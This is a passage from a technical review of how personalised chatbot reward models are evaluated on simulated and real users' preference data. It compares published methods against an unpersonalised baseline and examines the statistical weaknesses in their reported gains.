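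Experimenters can also use reward models to control how unusual a new user is. For example, they could train on users who each follow a mixture of all the reward models and test on users who follow only one. But if every simulated user's preferences are a weighted sum of the same few reward models, the central assumption of methods such as LoRe and PReF is true by construction. Those methods would then have an advantage that they might not have with real people.

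### How simulated choices differ from real ones

Language models playing a persona are less consistent than simulated users who follow a rule, whose preferences never change, but researchers can correct this. Singh and colleagues found that their first personas often did not contain enough information to decide between two responses. If a persona didn't mention diet, for example, the model might prefer vegan recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in another. In such cases, they had a language model choose at random and add a sentence to the persona that would lead to the same choice next time.

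This reduced the average entropy of the labels, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13. For a single pair, this is equivalent to giving the more common answer about 97% of the time instead of 66%. A user that consistent would repeat a choice about 94% of the time, compared with 68% for the people in the study described earlier, who judged the same responses again after three days. If labels were as consistent as the improved personas', the 12-point gain in the earlier example would appear as 11.3 points instead of 7.2.

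Singh and colleagues also discarded pairs whose label depended on the order of the two responses, and they generated new data when users disagreed too much. These are sensible ways to produce training data, but they also make the test easier, because the same procedure decides which chatbot wins. If the language model labels pairs using an unrealistic picture of a retired farmer's preferences, a chatbot can score well by learning that picture.

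Failure on simulated users is more informative than success. A method that can't learn one simple preference that a user follows without error is unlikely to cope with weaker and less consistent ones. VPL's result on birds and rabbits is therefore a serious warning, at least about encoders trained on only two types of user. A success such as that of PLUS shows that the method can recover a preference of a certain form from a few choices. It can't show whether real preferences have that form or stay the same from one topic to the next, because the experimenter decided both when writing the simulated users' rules.

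## Tests on recorded choices of unseen people

Researchers testing personalised reward models on real people have only a record of what each person chose. Most tests use records from PRISM, Chatbot Arena or Reddit TL;DR, which differ greatly in how many people they cover and how much each person contributed.

### Where the choices come from

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published PRISM in 2024. Each participant filled in a survey and then held up to six conversations, some on any subject and some about values or controversial issues. Several chatbots answered, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. Researchers turn these scores into preference pairs. Ryan and colleagues count 68,371 pairs from 1,396 people, about 49 per person.

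Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one. Its public dataset has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 people, so most of them voted only once or twice.

Reddit TL;DR contains Reddit posts, each with two summaries and a label marking the better one. OpenAI researchers collected the labels from paid workers who all followed the same instructions. *One Adapts to Any* drops everyone with fewer than 50 labels, which leaves 40 people with about 3,750 pairs each.

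PRISM therefore covers many people who each made a moderate number of choices, while TL;DR covers a few people who each made thousands. The TL;DR workers also had less room to disagree because they were applying the same standard.

Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, contains the parts of PRISM and Chatbot Arena that they consider suitable for testing personalisation. They filtered the data in three steps:

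1. They kept only users with at least five preference pairs.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed prompts and responses that leave no room for taste, such as a request to sort seven numbers. The test was whether two reasonable people could disagree about which response is better. This filter matched the researchers' own labels 83% of the time.
3. Five language models judged each remaining pair in both orders, and the researchers removed the pairs on which all five agreed.

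This left a quarter of the PRISM pairs (16,705, from about 720 participants) and 4% of the Chatbot Arena pairs (1,338, from 131 users). For each test user, the earliest 70% of pairs form the adaptation set and the rest form the test set.

The filters probably raise the share of contested pairs, which should favour personalised models. But they also keep pairs of nearly equal answers, where a person's choice may be close to random. The last step makes the benchmark especially hard for language-model judges, because it removes the pairs that are easy for them. SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues' method based on written personas, predicts 55.2% of these PRISM choices correctly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. In *One Adapts to Any*, which does not filter the pairs this way, the same method with a similar model gets 63.4%.

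### Four comparisons on PRISM

Four papers compare personalised reward models with a Bradley–Terry model, the unpersonalised baseline, on new PRISM participants.

| Method | Uses data about the user? | Nam and colleagues | Ryan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | *One Adapts to Any* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | No | 62.9% | 64.3% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Distributional preference learning | No | 65.3% | – | – | – |
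| Past choices in the prompt | Yes | 60.6% | – | – | – |
| GPO | Yes | – | 56.5% | 57.3% | 64.2% |
| VPL | Yes | 59.1% | 58.2% | 58.3% | 64.0% |
| PAL | Yes | – | 54.2% | 56.7% | 61.4% |
| LoRe | Yes | – | – | – | 63.1% |
| SynthesizeMe, trained reward model | Yes | – | 62.7% | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| PLUS | Yes | 59.7% | – | – | – |
| P-GenRM | Yes | – | – | 65.3% | – |
| MRM | Yes | – | – | – | 64.9% |

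Accuracies are comparable only within a column. Nam and colleagues use a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, while the others use models with about 8 billion. The middle two columns use the filtered pairs from PersonalRewardBench.

No personalised method beats Bradley–Terry in the first two columns. In the other two, P-GenRM leads it by 2.0 points, MRM by 0.7 and SynthesizeMe by 0.3. These gaps are much smaller than the gains on simulated users, where VPL beat Bradley–Terry by 25 points on contested UltraFeedback pairs.

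### Summaries that did not carry over to new people

Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 PRISM participants and tested on 308 others. Their method, PLUS, wrote a summary of each new person from three past choices. Its predictions were 3.2 points less accurate than the Bradley–Terry model's.

Distributional preference learning, another unpersonalised method, scored highest, at 65.3%. It learns each response's average reward and how much that reward varies, but it still predicts that everyone will choose the response with the higher average. Learning the variance could help during training, because the model can treat conflicting labels as disagreement instead of moving the averages to fit them.

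Nam and colleagues give no margins of error for this test. If it has 1,000 pairs, like their main PRISM test, each accuracy is uncertain by about 3 points, and by more if results from the same person are correlated. A gap of 3.2 points between PLUS and Bradley–Terry could therefore be partly due to chance.

The change from familiar to new people is more informative. PLUS went from 3.1 points ahead of Bradley–Terry on held-out conversations with people from the training data to 3.2 points behind it with new people, a drop of 6.3 points. All the other models with information about the user also went from slightly ahead to behind. These comparisons are not independent, since an unusually good or bad Bradley–Terry score would shift all of them. But distributional preference learning, which does not use information about the user, did not fall behind in the same way.

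Nam and colleagues attribute the result to a small dataset with very varied preferences. They add that the unpersonalised models do well on new people by predicting what the majority would choose. This explains why those models are hard to beat, but not why PLUS did worse, since PLUS could also have predicted the majority's choice without using its summaries.

The personalised models may instead have learned to recognise individuals. The oracle model in this test receives a participant's own ratings of eight qualities, such as factuality and creativity, each from 0 to 100. Two people would rarely give the same eight numbers, so the reward model could use them as a user ID and memorise what that person liked, which would not help with new people. Consistent with this, the oracle was 2.8 points ahead of Bradley–Terry on familiar people but 0.6 points behind on new ones.

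A written summary could identify people in the same way, and training the summariser to improve predictions for the training users would encourage this. Training raised PLUS's accuracy from 61.3% to 62.9% for the training users but lowered it from 62.3% to 59.7% for new users. This pattern is consistent with overfitting, although both changes are within the likely margin of error.

The summaries were more useful to GPT-4o, which had not trained on PRISM users. Nam and colleagues asked it which of two responses each of the 308 new people preferred. Its accuracy was 65.9% without the PLUS summary and 72.1% with it, a difference of 19 correct answers if there was one pair per person. GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without the summary.

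GPT-4o's gain may come from information about what PRISM participants generally like, rather than about the individual. The published summaries for three new participants all mention a liking for detailed answers, and two mention balance or diverse perspectives. GPT-4.1 may already account for such general preferences without a summary. Giving GPT-4o a different participant's summary would test this explanation, but Nam and colleagues report no such test.

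### How much the training data matters

In Ryan and colleagues' comparison, the Bradley–Terry model is 6 points more accurate than VPL and 10 points more accurate than PAL. Judging by the width of the published intervals, their test has roughly 3,000 PRISM pairs, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the Bradley–Terry model trained on far more data. It used the unfiltered dataset, including the test users' adaptation sets, which gave it 43,532 training pairs from PRISM. The 280 training users in the filtered benchmark would supply only about 6,500 pairs, assuming each had the average number.

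*One Adapts to Any* removes most of this difference. It trains the Bradley–Terry and personalised models on the same seen users, and most of the methods use the same embeddings, taken from the first version of the pretrained reward model Skywork-Reward. In this setup, VPL scores only 0.2 points below Bradley–Terry. Much of the 6-point gap in Ryan and colleagues' results therefore seems to come from the difference in training data, or from how they adapted the methods to the benchmark, rather than from personalisation itself.

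PAL still trails by 2.8 points and LoRe by 1.1. With equal data, most methods match the baseline but do not clearly beat it.

Ryan and colleagues' results also include a fairer comparison between two versions of one reward model. Both were trained on the unfiltered data, but one also received SynthesizeMe's personas. For models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, adding the personas changed accuracy by −0.1, −1.2 and +0.5 points on PRISM, and by 0, −1.1 and +0.7 points on Chatbot Arena. The average change is slightly negative on both datasets, and each change is well within the margin of error.

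The training data may have included too few personas for them to help. Ryan and colleagues could write personas for 59% of the PRISM training pairs but only 18% of the Chatbot Arena ones, because the other users had too little data. The Chatbot Arena reward model therefore had few examples from which to learn how to use a persona. The Arena results are also very uncertain. The published accuracies are consistent with a test of 284 pairs, or about three per user, and have margins of error of around 5 points.

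### MRM's small lead

*One Adapts to Any* tests its method, MRM, on 20 random divisions of 1,287 PRISM participants. With the same Skywork embeddings as most of the baselines, MRM scores 64.9% on unseen people, 0.7 points above Bradley–Terry. It scores 65.2% with embeddings from a newer version of Skywork-Reward, but the extra 0.3 points are not evidence for MRM. The newer version is itself 0.6 points more accurate than the older one before any training on PRISM, and the paper does not report a Bradley–Terry model trained on its embeddings.

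The paper marks only the version with newer embeddings as significantly better than the best baseline. All 20 divisions of the data use the same 1,287 people, so more repeats would not show whether the gain holds for a different population. The 0.7-point lead may be real, but it may not come from personalisation, because MRM also differs from the Bradley–Terry model in how it trains its shared part. The results do not include a test with a different user's adaptation set.

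### P-GenRM and information about the user

P-GenRM has the clearest lead over Bradley–Terry. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with 8-billion-parameter models, it scores 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 63.3% for Bradley–Terry, and 72.7% on Chatbot Arena, compared with 67.2%. If they kept the benchmark's division of users, these results are for unseen people.

Unlike the baseline, P-GenRM also reasons about the responses before scoring them. Part of the gain could come from better reasoning, which would help with any user. Zhang and colleagues do not report a version trained the same way but without the user's history.

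A smaller experiment separates these two effects better. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model different information about the user and measured its accuracy on 15% of their PRISM data:

| Information given to o3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| The user's self-description | 63.2% |
| Demographic details | 63.3% |
| The user's ratings of several qualities | 63.6% |
| A persona that o3 infers from past choices | 64.0% |
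| The user's instructions for an ideal chatbot | 64.2% |
| Persona, ratings and instructions together | 66.2% |

The model stays the same, so the differences come from the prompt. A persona based on past choices adds 1.6 points, and the three best sources together add 3.8. The persona makes o3 reason about the user's preferences before it scores the responses, so the 1.6 points may come partly from the extra reasoning. These results suggest that real people's preferences are partly predictable from information about them, and that a questionnaire may be at least as useful as a few past choices.

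When P-GenRM combines 16 scores based on the user's own history with scores from 8 similar users, accuracy rises to 68.1% on PRISM and 75.9% on Chatbot Arena. With similar users alone, accuracy falls to 57.7% and 66.9%. P-GenRM's predictions therefore depend on whose history it receives, even when the other users resemble the user. As with the swaps discussed earlier, the drop does not measure how much the user's own history helps.

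Increasing the number of similar users from 8 to 16 lowers accuracy on PRISM from 68.1% to 64.6%, which is odd because the formula gives the group's average the same weight in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also tried many settings and highlighted the best, so 68.1% is probably somewhat too high.

The P-GenRM paper describes a further experiment, on LaMP-QA, as a test of generalisation to unseen users. LaMP-QA is a set of personal questions with a profile of each user. Six language models answered the questions, and three others ranked the answers by criteria derived from the user's profile. P-GenRM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with those of the three models, compared with 0.619 for a general model with 235 billion parameters.

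No person ranked these answers, so the test is weak evidence about human choices. The difference between P-GenRM and the larger model is also smaller than it looks. With six items and no ties, the rank correlation for a single ranking can change only in steps of 0.057, and P-GenRM is one step ahead in two categories and one step behind in the third. Every category score is a possible value for a single ranking, so the scores seem to reflect one ranking per category, or perhaps a median, rather than an average over many users.

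### Fifty choices from each new person

On Reddit TL;DR, *One Adapts to Any* gives every method 50 choices from each unseen person. The 20 seen people supply either 100 or 150 training pairs each. For MRM, the table uses the version with the older embeddings:

| Accuracy on unseen people | 100 pairs per seen person | 150 pairs per seen person |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| GPO | 68.0% | 68.6% |
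| VPL | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| SynthesizeMe, trained reward model | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| MRM | 69.0% | 69.5% |

Personalisation looks somewhat better here than on PRISM. MRM leads Bradley–Terry by 1.2 or 1.3 points, and LoRe, which trails Bradley–Terry on PRISM, leads it here by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The paper claims "clear gains" for methods that take the user's data as input, but GPO gains at most 0.4 points and VPL is slightly behind the baseline.

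Each worker has almost 1,900 test pairs, so the accuracy measured for each is fairly precise. The main limit is that there are only 40 workers in total, so a few with unusual habits could change the ranking of the methods.

PAL performs poorly here, but in its original paper Chen and colleagues claim 36% higher accuracy on unseen TL;DR users than the best earlier method. A 36% relative gain over the Bradley–Terry model in the table would mean an accuracy of 92%, while no method in the table reaches 70%.

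The likely reason is that the two papers use the same posts but different preferences. Chen and colleagues' users differ only in a planted preference for longer or shorter summaries, similar to those in the experiments with simulated users. Because this preference is so simple, a few choices can raise accuracy on contested pairs from about 50% to nearly 100%. *One Adapts to Any* uses the workers' actual labels, which depend on many aspects of a summary and contain mistakes.

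PAL's settings may also have affected the result, since researchers with a competing method ran the replication. Their results for PAL contain at least one error. With 100 pairs per seen person, they list 65.8% for seen people, 65.9% for unseen people and 64.5% for everyone together, which is impossible when the two groups are the same size. But even very poor settings would be unlikely to turn a gain of 36% into a loss of 2 points. The 36% is best read as evidence that PAL can learn a simple preference about length.

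### The worst-served users

A small average gain could still matter if it came from people whose choices the shared model predicts poorly. *One Adapts to Any* therefore reports results for the unseen PRISM participants with the lowest accuracy. For MRM with the older embeddings, accuracy averages 37.9% for the lowest tenth of participants, 43.9% for the lowest fifth and 53.2% for the lowest half.

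An accuracy of 37.9% is worse than guessing, which seems to suggest that the model has these people's tastes backwards. But luck alone can produce low figures, as in the earlier example with 15 test pairs. With a true accuracy of 65% for everyone and independent pairs, the lowest tenth would average:

| Test pairs per person | Average of the lowest tenth |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 11 | 40% |
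| 24 | 47% |

With ten pairs the figure is 37%, so luck alone could produce the published result. The paper does not state how many test pairs each PRISM participant has, but it splits each person's data in half, and people had six conversations on average. One pair per conversation would leave about three test pairs per person. The lowest tenth should then score far below 37.9%, so there must be more than three. If the paper used all the pairs that Ryan and colleagues count, each person would have about 24.

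Under that assumption, luck explains only part of the spread. The three published averages fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 15 points between people. With 24 independent pairs, luck would contribute about 10 points, leaving about 11 for real differences, because variances add (15² ≈ 10² + 11²). The model's accuracy for people in the lowest tenth would then be about 49% on a fresh set of pairs. That is close to guessing, so the model would be nearly useless to them, but it would not systematically predict the opposite of their preferences.

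The real differences could be even smaller, because PRISM pairs from the same ranking are not independent. If 24 such pairs carry only as much information as about ten independent ones, there may be no real differences. Researchers could test this by identifying the people with the lowest accuracy on half of their test conversations, then measuring accuracy for those same people on the other half.

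Luck also complicates the comparison between methods. The paper reports that SynthesizeMe does worst for the worst-served people and attributes this to the instability of learning from examples in the prompt. But to save time, SynthesizeMe was tested on only a quarter of each person's test pairs. If that cut the number from 24 to 6, accuracy for the lowest tenth would fall from 47% to 29% even if the method's true accuracy were unchanged.

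During training, MRM gives extra weight to people whose choices it predicts badly. Removing this extra weight lowers the average for unseen people by 0.4 points and the figure for the lowest tenth by 0.7. Both drops are smaller than the standard deviation between random divisions, which is 0.8 or 0.9. Removing the learned starting point lowers both figures by 1.8 points, as we would expect if the starting point helps everyone about equally and doesn't especially help people with unusual tastes.

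Zhang and colleagues measure P-GenRM's accuracy in each of its clusters of PRISM users, which have more data than individual users. Accuracy ranges from 58% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone could produce this much variation, since the standard error for the median cluster, which has 105 samples, is 4.7 points. The results therefore show no sign that P-GenRM is less accurate for small clusters than for large ones. However, the clusters are based on P-GenRM's own descriptions of users, so a user whose taste it described wrongly could be in the wrong cluster.

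### Why the shared model is hard to beat

*One Adapts to Any* attributes the problem to the shortage of data from each person. Its few-choice experiment gives some support for this, since every method became more accurate as new users supplied more examples. On Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues found that SynthesizeMe's accuracy with a 70-billion-parameter judge rose by about 0.8 points for each extra choice, and that five choices were enough to beat the same judge without personalisation.

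The Arena trend is less convincing than it seems, because Ryan and colleagues measured accuracy at each number of choices only for people who had supplied at least that many. The median Arena user in the benchmark has seven choices in total, so the results for 15 choices come from a few heavy users, who may be easier to predict. PRISM showed no similar trend. Ryan and colleagues suggest this may be because extra choices there often concerned the same topic.

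The TL;DR results also suggest that a shortage of choices does not fully explain the small gains. Fifty choices per new person should be enough to learn a strong, simple preference, since 15 were enough for the tastes that Eldagla and colleagues planted in PRISM. Yet the largest gain over Bradley–Terry with the same embeddings was 1.3 points. Either the workers had similar tastes, as their common instructions would encourage, or their differences were too subtle for these methods to learn.

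Another possibility is that the models are trained on too few people. The PRISM tests train on between 280 and 1,000 people, and the TL;DR test on 20. The theory discussed earlier suggests that extra labels from the same people cannot make up for having too few of them. None of the four papers varies the number of training users while keeping the rest of the test the same, so their results don't show whether ten times as many people would help.

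Broad agreement between people would also produce a strong baseline, and there seems to be a lot of it even in PersonalRewardBench, whose filters are meant to keep pairs that reasonable people could disagree about. A Bradley–Terry model given no information about the individual still predicts 64% of the PRISM choices and 68% of the Arena ones, while an untrained judge with a similar language model gets about 53% on both. Much of what the filters keep as personal taste is therefore a preference that the dataset's users share.

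These explanations are compatible, and weak tastes would make each shortage worse. The results for seen people suggest that personalisation adds little accuracy even for people in the training data, so the models have little to lose on new people. In *One Adapts to Any*, VPL scores 64.6% on people from its training data and 64.0% on new people, LoRe 63.0% and 63.1%, and MRM 64.8% and 64.9%. Bradley–Terry, which is not personalised, scores 64.3% on the people it trained on.

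## Tests on new conversations and topics

Tests on new topics assume that some of a person's preferences carry over from one subject to another, which is more plausible for some preferences than for others. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, describes behavioural preferences, such as tone and reasoning style, as often stable across tasks, and topical preferences, such as opinions and likes or dislikes of particular things, as more variable. Greta's dislike of long or heavily hedged answers could affect her choices on almost any subject. Her opinion of rent control might help predict what she thinks of an answer about property tax, but not which repotting advice she will pick.

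### Does taste change with the subject?

*EXACT* claims that even a person's taste in style changes from prompt to prompt, and calls this "contextual preference shifts". In one of its examples, a user prefers an answer set out in steps when asking about cooking lasagne, but prefers flowing prose to a numbered list when asking for last-minute exam tips.

The user's taste may not have changed between these two choices. The rejected lasagne answer contained no recipe, and the rejected exam answer gave fewer tips, so the user may have picked the more useful answer both times. Carelessness could also explain the difference. At the 20% flip rate assumed earlier, someone who always prefers brevity would pick one shorter answer and one longer answer 32% of the time. Showing a real shift would take several choices on each subject.

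To deal with shifts, *EXACT* labels each of a user's past choices with the three attributes that best explain it, from a list of 42 such as "concise" and "formal". For a new prompt, it finds the most similar past prompt and uses only that prompt's attributes. On PRISM, *EXACT* predicted about 66% of choices correctly with each of three language models, compared with 55% to 59% when the same models received the user's whole history. It also beat a version that used the same set of attributes for every prompt.

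However, because of the loose data split described earlier, the most similar past prompt may be the test prompt itself, so the gain doesn't show that tastes depend on the topic. Each run also has only about 40 test pairs, so chance alone should make the accuracy vary by about 7 points between runs with different users. The reported variation for *EXACT* is 1 point or less, which is hard to explain.

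Splitting a history by topic also makes estimates noisier, because each one uses fewer choices. Suppose Greta has made three choices on each of four topics, and each choice gives an estimate of her liking for brevity with a variance of 4. The average of all 12 has a variance of 0.33, while the average of the three on one topic has a variance of 1.33. Using only those three is better if her taste on that topic differs from her overall average by more than 1, because the expected squared error from using all 12 is then more than 1² + 0.33 = 1.33. On a new topic she has made no choices, so the model has to use her choices on other topics anyway. *EXACT* proves a general version of this trade-off, but for the embeddings of prompts. The proof doesn't establish that preferences differ between topics.

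Shopping data gives some idea of how far real tastes carry over from one product category to another. *Multi-TAP* (2026) found that customers who buy expensive products in one category often don't in another. For some pairs of electronics categories, such as car and GPS products, only about 31% of customers kept the same tendency. *MemoryCD* (2026) gave language models a customer's history in one category to help them make predictions in another. For home and kitchen products, a history of electronics purchases reduced GPT-5's average error from 0.43 to 0.30, while a history of book purchases helped much less. Electronics have more in common with kitchen products than books do, such as the importance of durability and brand.

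Opinions may also carry over to new topics when they come from the same underlying values. *HugAgent* (2025) used GPT-4o to predict the views of four real people. The predictions were most accurate when GPT-4o had information about the person's views in the same domain, less accurate with information from another domain, and least accurate with none. This order held in all five runs for each person, which *HugAgent* treats as 20 consistent results. However, repeated runs on four people mainly show that GPT-4o's predictions are stable across runs.

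In *PACIFIC* (2026), a language model answered questions using a user's preferences from other domains. Its accuracy was 46.25% when those preferences reflected a mix of personality traits, and 82.5% when they all reflected the trait relevant to the question. But the researchers chose which preferences to include, and a real system would have to find the relevant parts of a user's history itself. *CUPID* (2025) tests whether models can use past conversations to infer preferences that depend on context. Its users are simulated, so it can't show how often real people's preferences depend on context.

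### PLUS on a sixth conversation

Nam and colleagues tested carry-over with their 1,000 seen PRISM participants by predicting choices in a held-out conversation:

| Model | Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | None | 59.8% |
| Past choices in the prompt | Three past choices | 60.1% |
| VPL | Three past choices | 60.4% |
| PLUS, untrained summariser | Three past choices | 61.3% |
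| Distributional preference learning | None | 61.8% |
| Self-stated preferences | Ratings of eight qualities | 62.6% |
| PLUS | Three past choices | 62.9% |

PLUS is 3.1 points ahead of Bradley–Terry on about 1,000 test pairs. This lead is probably real if the two models' predictions differ on 20% of pairs, which gives a margin of error of 2.8 points, but it could be luck if they differ on 30%, which raises the margin to 3.4 points.

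Distributional preference learning, which ignores the user, scores only 1.1 points below PLUS. Chance could explain a gap that small unless the two models agree on about 97% of pairs. The results are therefore weak evidence that PLUS learned anything about individuals that helped in a new conversation.

The model with self-stated preferences helps show whether tastes carry over to new conversations, because participants rated qualities such as factuality and creativity in general, not for any one subject. It beats Bradley–Terry by 2.8 points. If that lead is real, stable tastes help a little with a new conversation. The benefit may be even smaller, because the model could have used the ratings to recognise individual participants.

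The held-out conversation also may not be about a new topic, since participants chose their own subjects. Even if a subject was new to Greta, other participants had probably discussed it, so the shared part of the model would already have learned which answers people tend to like. Nam and colleagues don't report results by how closely each test conversation resembles the person's earlier ones, which would show whether the gain depends on repeated topics, as it did in Romanova and colleagues' news task.

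### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with summaries

Summaries from PLUS helped GPT-4o, but not GPT-4.1, to predict the choices of new PRISM users. Nam and colleagues ran the same test on known users, with held-out conversations about values and controversial subjects:

| Conversations | Number | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with summary | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-guided | 277 | 65.7% | 77.25% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
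| Controversial | 307 | 52.2% | 73% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| New users | 308 | 65.9% | 72.1% | 74.35% | 74.35% |

The largest gain is GPT-4o's 20.8 points on controversial subjects, or about 64 more correct answers, which is far too many to be luck. But GPT-4o alone did hardly better than chance on these conversations, while GPT-4.1 alone got 69.1%. Switching to GPT-4.1, without any information about the person, would therefore have given about four-fifths of the improvement.

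As with new users, the summaries may mainly have given GPT-4o information about what PRISM participants generally like. The instructions for writing them are to ignore the topics of past conversations, and they suggest dimensions such as verbosity and diversity. In one published example, a user who asked which gender is more important preferred an answer that explained how gender roles vary between cultures to one that declined to comment. A summary that mentions a liking for detail and diverse perspectives would point to the preferred answer, but many other participants' summaries would too.

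GPT-4.1's gains are better evidence of personalisation, since it needs less help with general preferences. With the summaries, it got 19 more answers right out of 584 on the two kinds of conversation with known users. This gain is unlikely to be luck if the summaries changed fewer than about 94 answers, but Nam and colleagues don't report how many changed. GPT-4.1 showed no gain for new users, which matches the results of PLUS's own reward model.

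Both judges are now old models, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones. The closest recent result is from *Personalized RewardBench*, where the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain, although an oracle was almost perfect. That benchmark normally leaves out the user's profile, so the result is more comparable to GPT-4.1 without summaries than with them. It also uses different data, so the similar percentages don't mean the two models are equally good.

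### Topics and rankings of chatbots

People who ask about different subjects may also prefer different chatbots. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked chatbots separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. They then correlated each user's ranking with the ranking based on everyone's votes, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which are updated after every vote, and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry estimates.

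Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail most users. But the individual rankings rest on very few votes. Someone with 25 votes spread over 20 chatbots has judged each chatbot only two or three times, which leaves a standard error of about 32 points on each chatbot's win rate. Suppose everyone had the same preferences, and the chatbots' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points. The correlation between this person's win rates and the true ones would then be about

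15 / √(15² + 32²) ≈ 0.42.

For a user with the average of 59 votes, it would be about 0.6. Much of the disagreement could therefore be noise. The two methods also estimate nearly the same thing from the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 probably arises because the estimates are unstable with so little data. Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences.

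Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each person's ratings of the chatbots from the topics and writing style of that person's prompts. This needs no votes from the person, so in principle it works for new users. They trained on 97 users and tested on 18 others. Using these features reduced the error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley–Terry ratings, compared with predicting the average ratings for everyone. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose their model design based on its performance on the same 18 users.

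Even a reliable link between users' topics and their chatbot rankings might not reflect their tastes. A programmer and a poet could want the same qualities in an answer and still rank chatbots differently, because one chatbot is better at code and another at verse. Gârbacea and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are only correlational. Information about a user's topics can therefore improve a reward model's predictions even if it doesn't indicate how the user would judge an answer on another topic.

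### Holding out whole domains

A stricter test removes a whole subject from the training data. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on HiCUPID, a benchmark for personalised assistants, with politics, music, finance, beauty and food held out. For each held-out domain, the model received five examples from the user and then wrote responses. An automated evaluator compared these with reference responses, and the win rate is the share of cases in which it preferred the model's.

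Ten earlier methods scored between 11 and 19 percentage points lower on the new domains than on the training domains. The best of them fell from 76.3% to an average of 63.4%. Wang, Han and colleagues' method fell only from 79.4% to 73.2%.

Their method keeps information about the user separate from information about the domain. A written summary describes the user's lasting preferences, while a set of vectors, built from similar training domains, describes how people usually discuss the subject. The model then adjusts a small set of weights to the user's examples in the new domain. A penalty keeps those weights close to a learned starting point, with a strength proportional to

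(1 / K) × (1 + αH),

where K is the number of examples, H measures how uncertain the model is about them, and α is a constant. With one example, the penalty is five times as strong as with five, if H stays the same. Removing the factor 1/K lowered the average win rate in the new domains from 73.2% to 69.6%.

The full method reached only 59.5% without any examples from the new domain, and 13.7 points more with five. A history from other subjects was therefore a poor substitute for examples from the new one. But the five examples also show the model what a good answer in that domain looks like, so the gain doesn't measure how much the user's taste had changed.

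Wang, Han and colleagues tested their method separately on unseen users, where it had a win rate of 43.5%, compared with 20.7% for the best alternative. These users had no personal history, so the improvement must come from better responses for people in general, or for people who ask about that domain, rather than from knowing the individual.

*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) tests a larger change, from one application to another. It uses a written summary of someone's behaviour in a recommendation task to personalise dialogue for the same person. The gains were modest in one such transfer, which the paper attributes to how little the source data contained about each person.

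### Crossing new users with new topics

None of these tests can show whether a new user and a new topic are harder together than their separate effects would suggest. That takes a crossed design, which measures all four combinations:

| | Topics in the training data | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Seen users | Ruth asks about gardening | Ruth asks about mortgages |
| Unseen users | Greta asks about gardening | Greta asks about mortgages |

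Researchers would remove every conversation about the held-out topics from the shared training data, whoever took part, along with everything by the unseen users. Greta's adaptation set would cover only familiar topics. For each combination, they would measure the gain over an unpersonalised baseline on the same pairs. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because people may agree more about mortgage answers than about gardening ones.

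Suppose personalisation adds 3 points for seen users on familiar topics, and either a new topic or a new user alone reduces this to 2 points. If the two losses added up, the gain for a new user on a new topic would be 1 point. A result of −1 would mean that the combination lowers the gain by 2 points more than expected. Giving Greta a second adaptation set about mortgages would help to find the cause. If a few mortgage choices restored the gain, the model could score mortgage answers but had lacked evidence about which ones she prefers.

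Such a test needs a lot of data. If the two models' predictions differ on 20% of pairs, 1,000 pairs in each combination of known or new user and known or new topic give a margin of error of 2.8 points for each gain. The margin is 5.5 points for the extra drop in the gain from combining a new user with a new topic. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about 3,400 pairs in each combination, and more if each person supplied several pairs.

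Recommender system researchers already use part of this design with real people. *EviSnap* (2026) predicts Amazon customers' ratings of books, films and music. Its test customers are absent from the training data, and it predicts their ratings in a second domain using only their reviews from a first. However, the training data includes other customers' ratings in the second domain, so the test does not show how well the model predicts ratings in a domain it was not trained on.

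The closest equivalent for reward models is a test in *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a reward model on news articles, emails and essays, then tested it on new authors. Given one sample of an author's writing, the larger version of the model picked the text closer to that author's style in about 94% of pairs from familiar genres. For three authors in unfamiliar genres, such as blogs and chat logs, it was right in 92.3% of 439 pairs.

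Writing style therefore seems to carry over well between genres, though the test covered only three authors. But the correct answer was a text by the author, or a close imitation, and nobody asked the authors which text they preferred. Tomasz, for example, may write in short, unsourced sentences and still want a source for every claim in the answers he reads.

No published study appears to have run the full crossed design on real people's choices between chatbot responses. PRISM could support a rough version if researchers sorted its conversations by topic. But participants chose what to talk about, so the people who discussed a held-out topic might have different preferences from those who didn't. A clean test would have to assign topics at random.

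## Whether better predictions give new users better responses

Recorded choices can show whether a reward model predicts which of two existing responses a new user would pick. The user benefits only if a chatbot uses those predictions to give them a better response than they would otherwise have received. The chatbot can fail to do this even when the predictions are good.

### From scores to responses

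Best-of-N sampling generates N candidate responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest for Greta. If N = 2 and the candidates resemble the pairs in the accuracy test, a model with 65% accuracy gives Greta the response she prefers 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick.

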